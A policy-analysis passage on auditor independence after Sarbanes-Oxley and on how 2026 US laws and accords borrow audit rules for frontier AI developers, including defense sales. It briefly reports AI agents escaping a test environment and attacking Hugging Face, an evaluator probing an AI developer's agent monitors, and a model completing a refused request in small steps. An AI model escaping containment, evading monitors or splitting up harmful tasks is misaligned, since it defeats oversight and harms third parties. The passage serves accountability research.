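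The second step has drawn the most attention. In 2003 the PCAOB temporarily adopted the accounting profession's own independence standards, and most are still in force. Hohl argued in May 2026 that the board should revise or rescind these standards because some conflict with newer SEC rules. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

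Removing PCAOB rules that duplicate the SEC's is sensible, but some of them are not duplicates. The SEC has its own ban on fees that depend on a result, so an auditor still couldn't charge a client a share of the tax it saved. But only the PCAOB specifically bars auditors from selling aggressive tax shelters to audit clients and from doing personal tax work for the executives who oversee a client's accounts. PwC's failure to inform audit committees in its 2019 case also broke a PCAOB rule. If the PCAOB rescinded all of these rules, the protections that only it provides would disappear unless the SEC adopted them.

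At a conference on June 4, Hohl responded to the charge that he is weakening auditor independence: "Nothing could be further from the truth" (Ho 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He said he wanted clear and workable rules, and argued that investors also benefit when companies have a choice of auditors. But the firms helped cause the shortage of eligible auditors by choosing to sell consulting to so many companies. Looser rules would ease the shortage without requiring the firms to give up any of that consulting.

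McKenna calls the review "opportunistic deregulation". She thinks the main beneficiaries would be private equity firms, which have been buying accounting firms, and the Big Four's tax practices. She also points out that Hohl is a former EY partner, as are the PCAOB's chairman and the head of the board that writes American accounting standards. Hohl has said that he advised private equity firms after retiring from EY. None of this proves his motive, and her prediction can't be tested yet because there is no draft rule.

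McKenna also expects this SEC to leave the firms alone, but there is some evidence against that. On August 5, 2026, the agency named the head of a new enforcement unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). He had recently been deputy general counsel of RSM, a large accounting firm. The unit and the SOX Group, which the SEC began staffing in March, could offset some of the cuts at the PCAOB, but the unit is too new to have a record.

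### Alliances with AI companies

The large audit firms now use software from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to automate parts of their audits. McKenna reports that they have also signed alliances to market these companies' products to their own tax and consulting clients. A firm in such an alliance earns more when the AI company does well. If it also audited that company, it would repeat EY's mistake with PeopleSoft.

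Hohl's example is harder. An audit firm might sell a payroll system with a software company it doesn't audit, whose product runs on a model from an AI developer the firm does audit. The firm has no contract with its audit client, but every sale brings the client revenue. Hohl said in December 2025 that he wanted to know how common such arrangements were and how firms monitored them. He also suggested that the independence rules might have to change to deal with them, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026). He hasn't said whether he would prefer the rules to ban more of these ties or permit more.

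The question will become urgent if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because both will then need auditors who meet the SEC's standards. McKenna has inferred that EY probably audits Anthropic, but neither company has confirmed it. If a developer has alliances with all of the Big Four, it may have to end one to get an auditor of that size.

### Fewer outside checks on internal controls

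On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed to exempt many more companies from Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires an outside auditor to report on a company's internal controls. Managers would still assess the controls themselves. The auditor's report would be required only for companies in the SEC's top category. To be in that category, a company would need at least $2 billion of publicly held shares, up from $700 million now, and five years of public reporting. *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions* (Ho, 2026) reported that the category would shrink from 35.4 to 19.2 percent of public companies.

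Business groups say that auditors' reports on companies' controls cost more than they are worth and discourage companies from going public. The 81 percent of companies that would be exempt under the SEC's proposal, many of which are exempt already, account for only about 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Most of the money invested in public companies would therefore remain in those whose auditors check their controls.

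But that figure describes companies that are already public, and the five-year wait would apply to newly public companies of any size. An accountant quoted by Ho expected SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to benefit. Under the current rules, each would need an auditor's report on its controls by its second annual filing. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the SEC's program an "assault on investors" and argued that companies stay private because private money is plentiful, not because audits are expensive.

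The SEC expects to issue final versions of its main proposals in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). The law firm doubts that all of them will outlast the current administration, which has two years left.

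## Audit rules borrowed for AI assessment, 2022 to 2026

Illinois and California passed laws on outside checks of AI developers in the same year that the SEC proposed to exempt more companies from an outside check on their controls. Both states borrowed from financial auditing, as AI researchers had urged since at least 2022.

### How the precedent entered AI policy

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues compared audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health to draw lessons for AI policy. They looked at who selects the auditor and who pays, and concluded that audits would achieve little unless lawmakers settled questions like these.

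Markus Anderljung and colleagues applied the idea of auditor independence to the most capable language models in 2023. They used Enron as their example of failed scrutiny, and listed independence among the things outside evaluators need, along with access, expertise and resources.

The US Commerce Department published a report on AI accountability in March 2024. The report, which had no legal force, recommended that federal agencies require independent audits of high-risk AI systems and that the government use its contracts to make suppliers adopt sound practices.

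### A plan for auditing whole companies

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published the most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Several of the 48 contributors work for organizations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if governments required audits.

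The case for borrowing audit rules starts from the developers' incentives. A company that wants to release a model on schedule may press its safety staff to test less or to approve the model early. Outside evaluators are in a weak position to correct this. Most have only the access that any customer has. The few with better access depend on the developer's goodwill to keep it, and sometimes also depend on the developer for money. They usually work under confidential contracts, and developers don't always name them.

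Some closer checks had already taken place. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field. They also call it promising that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but American audit firms reviewed one another before 2002, with poor results.

The paper's main technical argument is that auditors should examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A developer runs many versions at once, including some built for a single customer. The paper mentions versions for government agencies that may have different guardrails. An auditor who tested only the public chatbot would miss a model like the one with "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon requested from OpenAI.

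The developer may also change the system after the audit by giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter. Combining parts that are each safe can create a dangerous system. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out in small steps as part of a larger program. A company can also protect its public service well while leaving the model easy to steal.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The paper defines misuse as the work of "malicious actors", and its examples include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An army using a model lawfully would probably fall outside that definition, so an auditor could follow the plan without measuring how much the model increases military capability. The paper also advises governments to require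 audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements in defense and health. A defense ministry that took this advice would learn more about its supplier's safety practices, but not necessarily how much the model adds to its own power.

### Four levels of assurance

Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

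| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | The main systems in more depth, decision records, staff in several departments | Long-running concealment, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
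| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor takes most of the developer's statements on trust. The paper's sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests and confirms that the tested model is the one customers are using. This is closer to what the engineers in Gujarat did when they measured the smoke again.

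The paper recommends level 1 for all developers of highly capable models and level 2 as the next goal for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out levels 3 and 4. The paper estimates that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment begins soon. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

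### Who would pay these auditors, and who would check them

Many of the proposed independence rules are familiar from accounting. A lead auditor may not own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs. Audit organizations must keep audits apart from consulting and avoid depending on one client. In other fields, one client may typically provide no more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's yearly fees, but the paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit because there are few leading developers to audit.

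Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who leave to join a developer. If these periods excluded too many experts, a developer's recent employees could still do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Anyone deviating from the usual rules would have to explain why publicly.

The paper accepts that banning fees that depend on the audit's result isn't enough, because an auditor may still be lenient with a company to win next year's contract. It calls for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors, with progress by the end of 2026, and discusses the options in an appendix. But it makes payment by someone other than the developer a firm requirement only at level 3. At the two levels it recommends now, the developer could still choose and pay its auditor.

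That order is hard to justify. Stopping the audited party from choosing its auditor and paying it directly has some of the best experimental support of any audit reform, and it needs no new technology. Gujarat did this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool. A few developers could pay into a similar fund for ordinary level 1 audits, although someone would have to run it.

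The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB that would set standards, certify auditors, check the quality of their audits and decertify those that do poor work. Copying public inspection makes sense, given the research on the PCAOB's inspections. But the government would have the final say on the standards, which leaves them open to political change, as the PCAOB's retreat on quality control in 2026 showed.

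Private auditors would still do most of the audits. The paper's reasons are that governments probably can't hire enough specialists or keep up with new models, and that no single institution should hold all the power over AI. Governments would set minimum requirements and punish negligent auditors.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to companies that develop the most capable models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act.

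The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays the fee. It may not hire an auditor with which it shares a financial interest, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in the accounting magazine CPA Practice Advisor. Sarbanes-Oxley goes further by also banning auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit and by requiring audit committees to oversee the auditors.

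According to the CPA Practice Advisor column, the act provides for no license, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Auditors must be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but no public body is responsible for checking that they do.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a level 2 audit costs about $1 million, a developer could skip its first audit and pay a fine no larger than the cost of the audit. Either amount is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. An expense that small is not a good reason to oppose the audits, but a fine of the same size also gives the company little reason to have one.

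The Illinois act may not cover military use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions closely follow those of SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. If Illinois kept that exclusion, the act would not require auditors to consider the Pentagon's lawful use of a model.

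### California regulates the auditors but requires no audits

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public registry, and from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering first. The law doesn't require any developer to have such an audit.

Its independence terms, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), are the closest of any AI law to the accounting rules. They forbid:

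- auditing a company in which the auditor has any interest, financial or otherwise, that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgment
- auditing systems or controls that the auditor designed, built or operated for the company
- seeking or accepting a job with the company while working on its audit
- assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit.

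The first of these resembles the SEC's general test, and the second is a ban on self-review. The law doesn't specify who must choose the auditor, so the developer chooses, and it allows a reasonable audit fee. An earlier draft made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. The legislature dropped this requirement, so an auditor who avoids discussing a job during the audit can start looking for one at the same company when the audit ends. Sarbanes-Oxley does impose a wait for senior finance jobs.

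The state has no program for inspecting registered auditors. Its Government Operations Agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, and can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem. The law protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct, which could matter because an outsider would rarely know enough to complain.

The second law, SB 813, lets the same agency designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations." The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows the company under assessment to pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must be free of the company's control. By 2028 the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons including conflicts of interest and false statements. Designated auditors must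 report every year on their methods and on any change in funding that affects their independence. These requirements go further than those in Illinois but don't provide for regular inspection of audits.

The system is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, so developers have little reason to use it. Under an early draft, if an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless a person suing over an injury proved otherwise, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping the presumption made audits less attractive to developers, but it also removed a strong incentive to look for an auditor likely to grant a certificate.

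Neither California law mentions defense sales or military capability. SB 813 mentions national security only as a reason an auditor may black out parts of its reports.

Both states borrowed accounting's conflict-of-interest rules but left out its regular inspections. They also let the developer choose and pay its auditor. So they copied the part of the accounting rules that research supports least, though the AI laws have produced no results to judge yet.

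### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

The accord has four layers. For the first two, each company promises controls over what its models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and an internal team to confirm that the controls work. The third is "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

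The internal team resembles the internal audit departments of large companies. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, had argued since 2023 that AI developers need such a department, reporting to the board instead of to the executives whose work it checks. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves. Reporting to the board gives staff some protection from a chief executive who wants to release a model, but their interests still depend on the company's success.

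The board committee looks like the audit committee that Sarbanes-Oxley makes responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its fee. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quotes most of the accord in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted passages say only that the committee will oversee the auditor and receive its reports. They don't specify who picks or pays the auditor, which ties would disqualify it, or whether anyone will inspect its work. They also don't mention military capability, although five of the six companies had agreements to supply AI to the Pentagon.

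The accord also leaves the standards to the companies. It sets up no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and the signers will meet regularly to agree on best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. American accountants similarly wrote their own auditing standards before 2002.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as staff make them. But she also spends her days with the people she is judging, and may grow as used to their views as a long-serving audit partner does to a client's. Her independence will depend largely on who can remove her. A developer with that power could dismiss a troublesome evaluator as easily as Andersen took Carl Bass off its Enron work.

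### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over how it tests its models. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

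The state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke unfair competition law. The reported claims concern unsafe testing and misleading promises, not the conflict of interest in a developer judging its own product. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. The remedies described in press accounts don't include an outside auditor.

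The case still bears on self-assessment because Bonta claims that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive, so a developer that describes its own precautions too generously may have to defend that description in court. Bonta also depends on OpenAI for some of his evidence. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the company told his office it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta says nobody knows the true extent of the problem because OpenAI isn't open enough.

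OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

### Three objections to AI audits

Business groups object that the field has no standards to audit against. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier version of AB 1405 was "premature" and that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. The final law partly supports her point, since it requires auditors to follow recognized standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that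 there are no agreed detailed criteria.

Without an industry standard, an auditor can conclude less, but can still check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and followed its own rules for releasing models. However, the developer can make its promises vague or leave a subject out. If its safety framework sets no threshold for conventional weapons, for example, an auditor who checks compliance with the framework has nothing to report about those weapons.

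The second objection is that too few people are qualified to do the audits. The CPA Practice Advisor column says Illinois has required the services of a profession that "does not exist", and the first audits are due to start in little more than a year. Large accounting firms know how to run an audit, but their marketing alliances with AI companies may compromise their independence. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the new ones, so whether these firms count as independent may depend on how those rules treat such alliances.

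Specialist evaluators understand the models better, but many of the experts own shares in the developers. The revenue threshold in Illinois helps because only a handful of companies will need an audit, but it also leaves auditors with few potential clients. An organization that audited two developers for equal fees and did no other work would get half its income from each, far above the usual 15 percent limit.

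The third objection is that audits may reassure people without informing them. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes a clean opinion rules out fraud while the auditor has promised much less. Deloitte gave Andersen a passing report in January 2002, which shows how little a favorable review can mean. An AI audit may also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their systems.

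The paper recommends that auditors publish at least a summary of what they examined, how confident they are and what they left out, and that the audit's conclusion lapse when the system changes. AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe the limits of its work, but only in a report to the developer, and the law doesn't make that report public. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that it had passed an audit even if nobody had tested the version it sells to the military.

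## What each rule would mean for an AI developer's defense sales

Illinois and California borrowed rules from financial auditing but did not address military customers. To apply the American audit rules to a developer that sells to the Pentagon, we first have to decide who corresponds to the auditor, because most of the rules restrict what auditors may sell and don't restrict the companies they audit.

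### Who stands in the auditor's place

Developers' own staff do most capability assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, describes a process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate. Outsiders may confirm or add to the teams' findings.

These teams do much the same job as a company's finance department, which prepares the accounts before the audit. Nobody expects finance staff to be independent of their employer. Sarbanes-Oxley instead requires senior executives to certify the accounts and an outside firm to check them.

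A developer could also set up an internal audit department that reports to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a department could check the model itself as well as who approves releases and how. The paper acknowledges that in-house auditors raise more doubts about independence than outside ones. Large public companies that have internal auditors still need an outside audit.

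An outside evaluator is the closest equivalent to an audit firm. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. The tests exposed several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind inside a leading developer.

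Government testers are harder to classify. They resemble bank examiners more than accounting firms, since they don't depend on the developer for fees. But the National Security Agency, which runs a voluntary testing program under an executive order of June 2026, is part of the Defense Department. If it tested a model that the Pentagon wanted to buy, the tester and the buyer would answer to the same secretary. OpenAI has suggested that federal testing might go through the Commerce Department, according to Broadband Breakfast.

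| In a financial audit | For a model sold to the military |
|---|---|
| Finance staff who prepare the accounts | The developer's assessment team |
| Executives who certify the accounts | The leaders who approve a release |
| The outside audit firm | An outside evaluator |
| The audit committee | A board committee on safety |
| The PCAOB | No equivalent yet |
| Investors and lenders | The military buyer, and people the model could help to harm |

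Section 201, the best-known ban in Sarbanes-Oxley, stops an audit firm from selling certain services to a company it audits. If an outside evaluator corresponds to the audit firm and an AI developer to the audited company, an equivalent rule would limit what the evaluator could sell to the developer. It wouldn't stop the developer from selling a model to the Pentagon.

Some evaluators sell to the developers they judge. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point out that Scale AI sold services to OpenAI and Cohere while publishing rankings that included their models. To show how this could distort a ranking, they had two AI models stand in for the staff of two such companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of a third model on each set. The two stand-ins then judged both copies on 805 new questions.

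One judge chose the copy trained on its own answers 51 percent of the time, while the other chose it only 39 percent of the time. Changing the judge therefore turned a near tie into a clear loss, although neither judge had tried to cheat. Both judges were AI models, and Bansal and Maini did not see the effect in Scale AI's rankings.

Few authors have tried to connect the audit rules with military sales. Failure-First, a self-published research project, comes closest. It discusses Arthur Andersen and Sarbanes-Oxley alongside Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and a shorter piece from the project asks whether one organization can be both "a government AI contractor and a credible AI safety evaluator". But it doesn't work through the audit rules one at a time, and its scores for each organization's independence are its own and unverified. An article in Tech Policy Press draws lessons from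 Enron for AI companies in general. This section's application of each rule to defense sales is therefore inference.

### One percent of revenue

For a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, a defense contract worth up to $200 million would equal at most 1 percent of a year's revenue. Biddle reported that OpenAI's contract for the same amount runs for two years. Over two years, the hypothetical developer would receive at most about $100 million a year on average, or 0.5 percent of its revenue.

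Enron's fees made up almost exactly the same share of Andersen's revenue as the Pentagon's payments do of the developer's. Andersen's chief executive thought that share was too small to have influenced the audit, and the developer's chief executive could say the same about the Pentagon. In both cases, whether the share is too small to have an influence depends on whose revenue we count.

Suppose the developer's defense department has 150 people and brings in $125 million a year, 80 percent of it from the contract. If the Pentagon canceled the contract, the effect on the company would be small, but most of those 150 people might need new jobs, and the head of the department would lose the follow-up contracts she was hoping for. The 2014 study of audit firms found the clearest signs of harm where auditors could still hope to sell more.

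Unlike David Duncan at Andersen, who depended on Enron's fees and also ran its audit, the developer's head of defense sales normally wouldn't sign the capability assessment. Her incentive can distort the assessment only if she can influence the people who sign it, for example by complaining about a strict tester to the chief executive. Enron made a similar complaint about Carl Bass, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

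The developer could also lose more than the contract's value, because the government's ban on Anthropic extended to defense contractors. If companies with defense contracts bought $2 billion of our developer's services, a similar ban would threaten 10 percent of its revenue, which would worry the chief executive as much as the head of defense sales.

### Keeping assessors out of the sale

A literal version of Section 201 would make an outside evaluator choose between testing our developer's models and selling the developer other things. Suppose the evaluator earns $1 million a year from the developer for assessments and $9 million for training data. It would probably keep the data business and give up the assessments, much as an accounting firm gives up an audit client it would rather advise. The developer would then have one fewer evaluator to choose from, and there are already few.

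The ban would affect defense sales only if it applied inside the developer. No one who assessed a model could also sell it to the military or adapt it for military use. OpenAI's amended contract provides for its engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. An engineer who spent six months there adapting the model to officers' needs and then joined the team assessing the next version would be judging her own work.

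The same separation would affect the risk forecasts that the Pentagon ordered in 2025. Our developer could still write them, but its assessment team could not write them as part of the sale. If the developer has 60 people who can test for dangerous abilities, and 15 of them help with the contract, it would have to hire 15 more or do less testing or less contract work.

The audit research only weakly supports this ban. The best argument for it rests on only a single case, Enron's Raptors, in which Andersen reviewed its own advice.

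### A board committee that approves the contract first

A literal copy of the rule on advance approval would again cover only what the evaluator sells to the developer. A more useful rule would require a committee of outside directors to read an assessment of the model version the military would receive before approving each defense contract and every major change to it.

Suppose the Pentagon asked our developer for a model with "minimal refusal rates", as it asked OpenAI. The sales staff could not accept the clause until the assessment team had tested the altered model and the committee had approved its sale. If the two sides dropped the clause during negotiations, the committee would have nothing to approve, but it would still record the customer's request in its minutes.

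Charnock and colleagues name two existing bodies, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, to which evaluators could take serious concerns that managers hadn't resolved. Internal auditors could check that the version delivered was the one the committee had approved. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of how a company makes decisions to cost less and stay current longer than audits of its models.

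Approval would take time, and some directors would need security clearances. A two-week review would probably have delayed OpenAI's February agreement to put its models on classified networks, a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed" (The Intercept). A developer might lose a contract to a competitor that could sign sooner. The Pentagon could remove that risk by requiring the same review of every supplier.

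Enron's directors welcomed Andersen's double role as auditor and consultant, which gives little reason to expect a board committee to refuse many contracts. A committee that hears only from managers who want the contract will probably approve it, so the outside evaluator would need to be able to speak to the directors alone.

### Pay and shares

If the American rule on audit partners' pay applied to our developer, nobody on the assessment team and no leader who approves releases could earn a bonus for winning or keeping the defense contract.

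This would cost almost nothing, but it would leave the larger incentive in place, because many employees of AI developers own shares in them. Suppose a tester owns $2 million in shares. If the contract raised the company's value by 1 percent, she would gain $20,000. If a harsh assessment delayed the model for all customers and cut the company's value by 10 percent, she would lose $200,000. Her shares would give her far more reason to approve the model in general than to please the Pentagon.

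The developer could pay testers in cash, or hold back their shares for several years, by which time any damage would be more likely to have come out. It could also reward careful work directly. The Tech Policy Press article on Enron argues that staff will cut corners on risk unless managing it counts toward their bonuses, raises and promotions. British audit firms have to pay partners mainly for quality, though nobody has shown what that rule achieved by itself.

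According to another Tech Policy Press article, many outside evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on the developers they assess. If our developer pays $1 million to an evaluator with a budget of $5 million, the fee is 0.005 percent of the developer's revenue but a fifth of the evaluator's budget. A ban on sales bonuses would not reduce this dependence, but paying evaluators from a common pool, as in Gujarat, would help.

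### Changing jobs and changing evaluators

The nearest equivalent of the American cooling-off rule would make an outside evaluator wait at least a year before taking a job overseeing capability assessment at our developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest extending the wait to jobs at the developer's competitors.

A literal version of the cooling-off rule would not cover officials who move from the Pentagon to a developer, because the Pentagon is the developer's customer, not its auditor. OpenAI's head of national security initiatives made such a move. If the government also tested models, an official could judge a developer's model and then go straight to work for that developer, which would strengthen the case for a waiting period.

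Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so a tester who waited a year before joining the developer would miss about three of them. She would then know less about the developer's current systems, which protects the evaluator's independence but hurts her career. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because so few people have the skills, and would rely more on disclosure.

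There is little research on whether waiting periods improve audits, so the case for them rests mostly on common sense and on the leaks from the PCAOB to KPMG.

Like new auditors, the evaluators brought in by rotation would know less about the company. METR reported that some of the weaknesses at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. At a defense contractor, each new evaluator might also have to wait for a security clearance.

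The loss of knowledge is a better objection to changing AI evaluators than the cost. If the change raised the cost of a $1 million assessment by as much as GAO's highest estimate for audits, the first year would still cost only about 1 percent of our developer's contract.

Since the audit evidence for rotation is weak, a sensible compromise is to keep the same evaluators at the developer and have colleagues who don't work there review their findings from time to time. Charnock et al. recommend this when there are too few evaluators to rotate.

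### Inspecting evaluators and publishing the money

Public inspection has the best support of any rule that Congress adopted in 2002. Under a similar rule for AI, an independent body would read the evaluator's files on the developer and check whether the evidence justified the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more demanding check, in which a second evaluator with the same access repeats the assessment.

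METR's other visit to a developer was in the summer of 2026, when it and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They disclosed that they couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An inspector's job would be to catch evaluators who worked under similar limits but still claimed to be certain.

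Inspection would be cheap for companies of this size. A body with 30 inspectors, at $400,000 each including overheads, would cost $12 million a year. If six developers split this equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.01 percent of our developer's revenue. With so few developers, the inspectors could also review every major assessment instead of a sample. It would be difficult to find 30 qualified people who worked for neither the developers nor the evaluators.

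A rule requiring the developer to disclose fees would cost it the least. The developer would publish what it paid each evaluator, listing payments for assessments separately from all other payments. Bansal and Maini propose a similar "Financial Incentive Statement," in which evaluators declare their ties to developers.

The accounting rule would not require the developer to publish its defense revenue, so that requirement would have to be added. If the developer published only the total, readers would see that the Pentagon supplied 0.5 percent of revenue and would probably stop worrying. A more informative report would show how much of the income of the developer's defense division came from the contract, and whether anyone who approved the model's release earned a bonus from it. Some amounts might be classified, though the Pentagon itself announced the $200 million contract ceilings.

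The research on audit fees suggests that disclosure may not improve the assessments. But the 2001 disclosures at least let outsiders study the problem, which nobody can yet do for AI developers.

### When the customer also makes the rules

The US government buys AI models and would also oversee whoever assessed them, whereas the SEC oversees auditors but did not buy energy from Enron. Failure-First argues that independent evaluation is impossible when the same government is the main funder, customer and regulator.

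That overstates how much money is at stake, since our developer gets 99.5 percent of its revenue elsewhere. But it is right about the government's power over a supplier, which Anthropic's experience shows can be used to punish in ways no ordinary customer could.

According to a 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract", in which the limits on military AI depend on what each company can negotiate. Anthropic, for example, agreed in December 2025 to let the military use its models for missile and cyber defense, but refused other uses. A company that needs the sale is poorly placed to set rules for its customer.

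A buyer has good reason to check that a product works. A commander whose targeting software fails may lose soldiers, and a department that pays for an exaggerated ability wastes its money. Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, that the Pentagon needed independent assessment of the developers' claims because the contracts concerned critical national security problems. She accepted that some experimental projects might not require testing. The 2025 contracts were for prototypes, so under that exception a model could spend a long time in an experimental project before anyone had to test it properly.

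The Pentagon has much less reason to check whether a model gives it too much power. An overseer from another part of the government would have to do that. GAO works for Congress and already investigates defense programs, so Congress could ask it to review assessments of military models. Congress could also write some of the limits into law, which would take them out of contract negotiations. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

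This answer depends on Congress wanting to act. The Brennan Center, a law and democracy think tank, judged the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and expected the Trump administration to weaken them further. The PCAOB's recent history also shows that a separate body stays independent only while the administration that appoints its members allows it.

### Secrets and the people cleared to see them

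An accountant can learn to audit an airline without ever having worked for one, but it is harder to learn how an army chooses targets without having served in one or worked for its suppliers. Much of the information is also classified, so an evaluator might need the Pentagon's permission to see it, and the Pentagon could withdraw that permission after an unwelcome report.

A developer may not know how the military uses its model, and outside evaluators would probably know even less. The Intercept reports that Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he didn't know.

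Other fields have found ways to let outsiders examine secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", small groups who see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues note that the United States keeps at least two resident federal inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Retired officers could join an evaluator's team if they had no financial ties to the developer and had been out of the service for some time.

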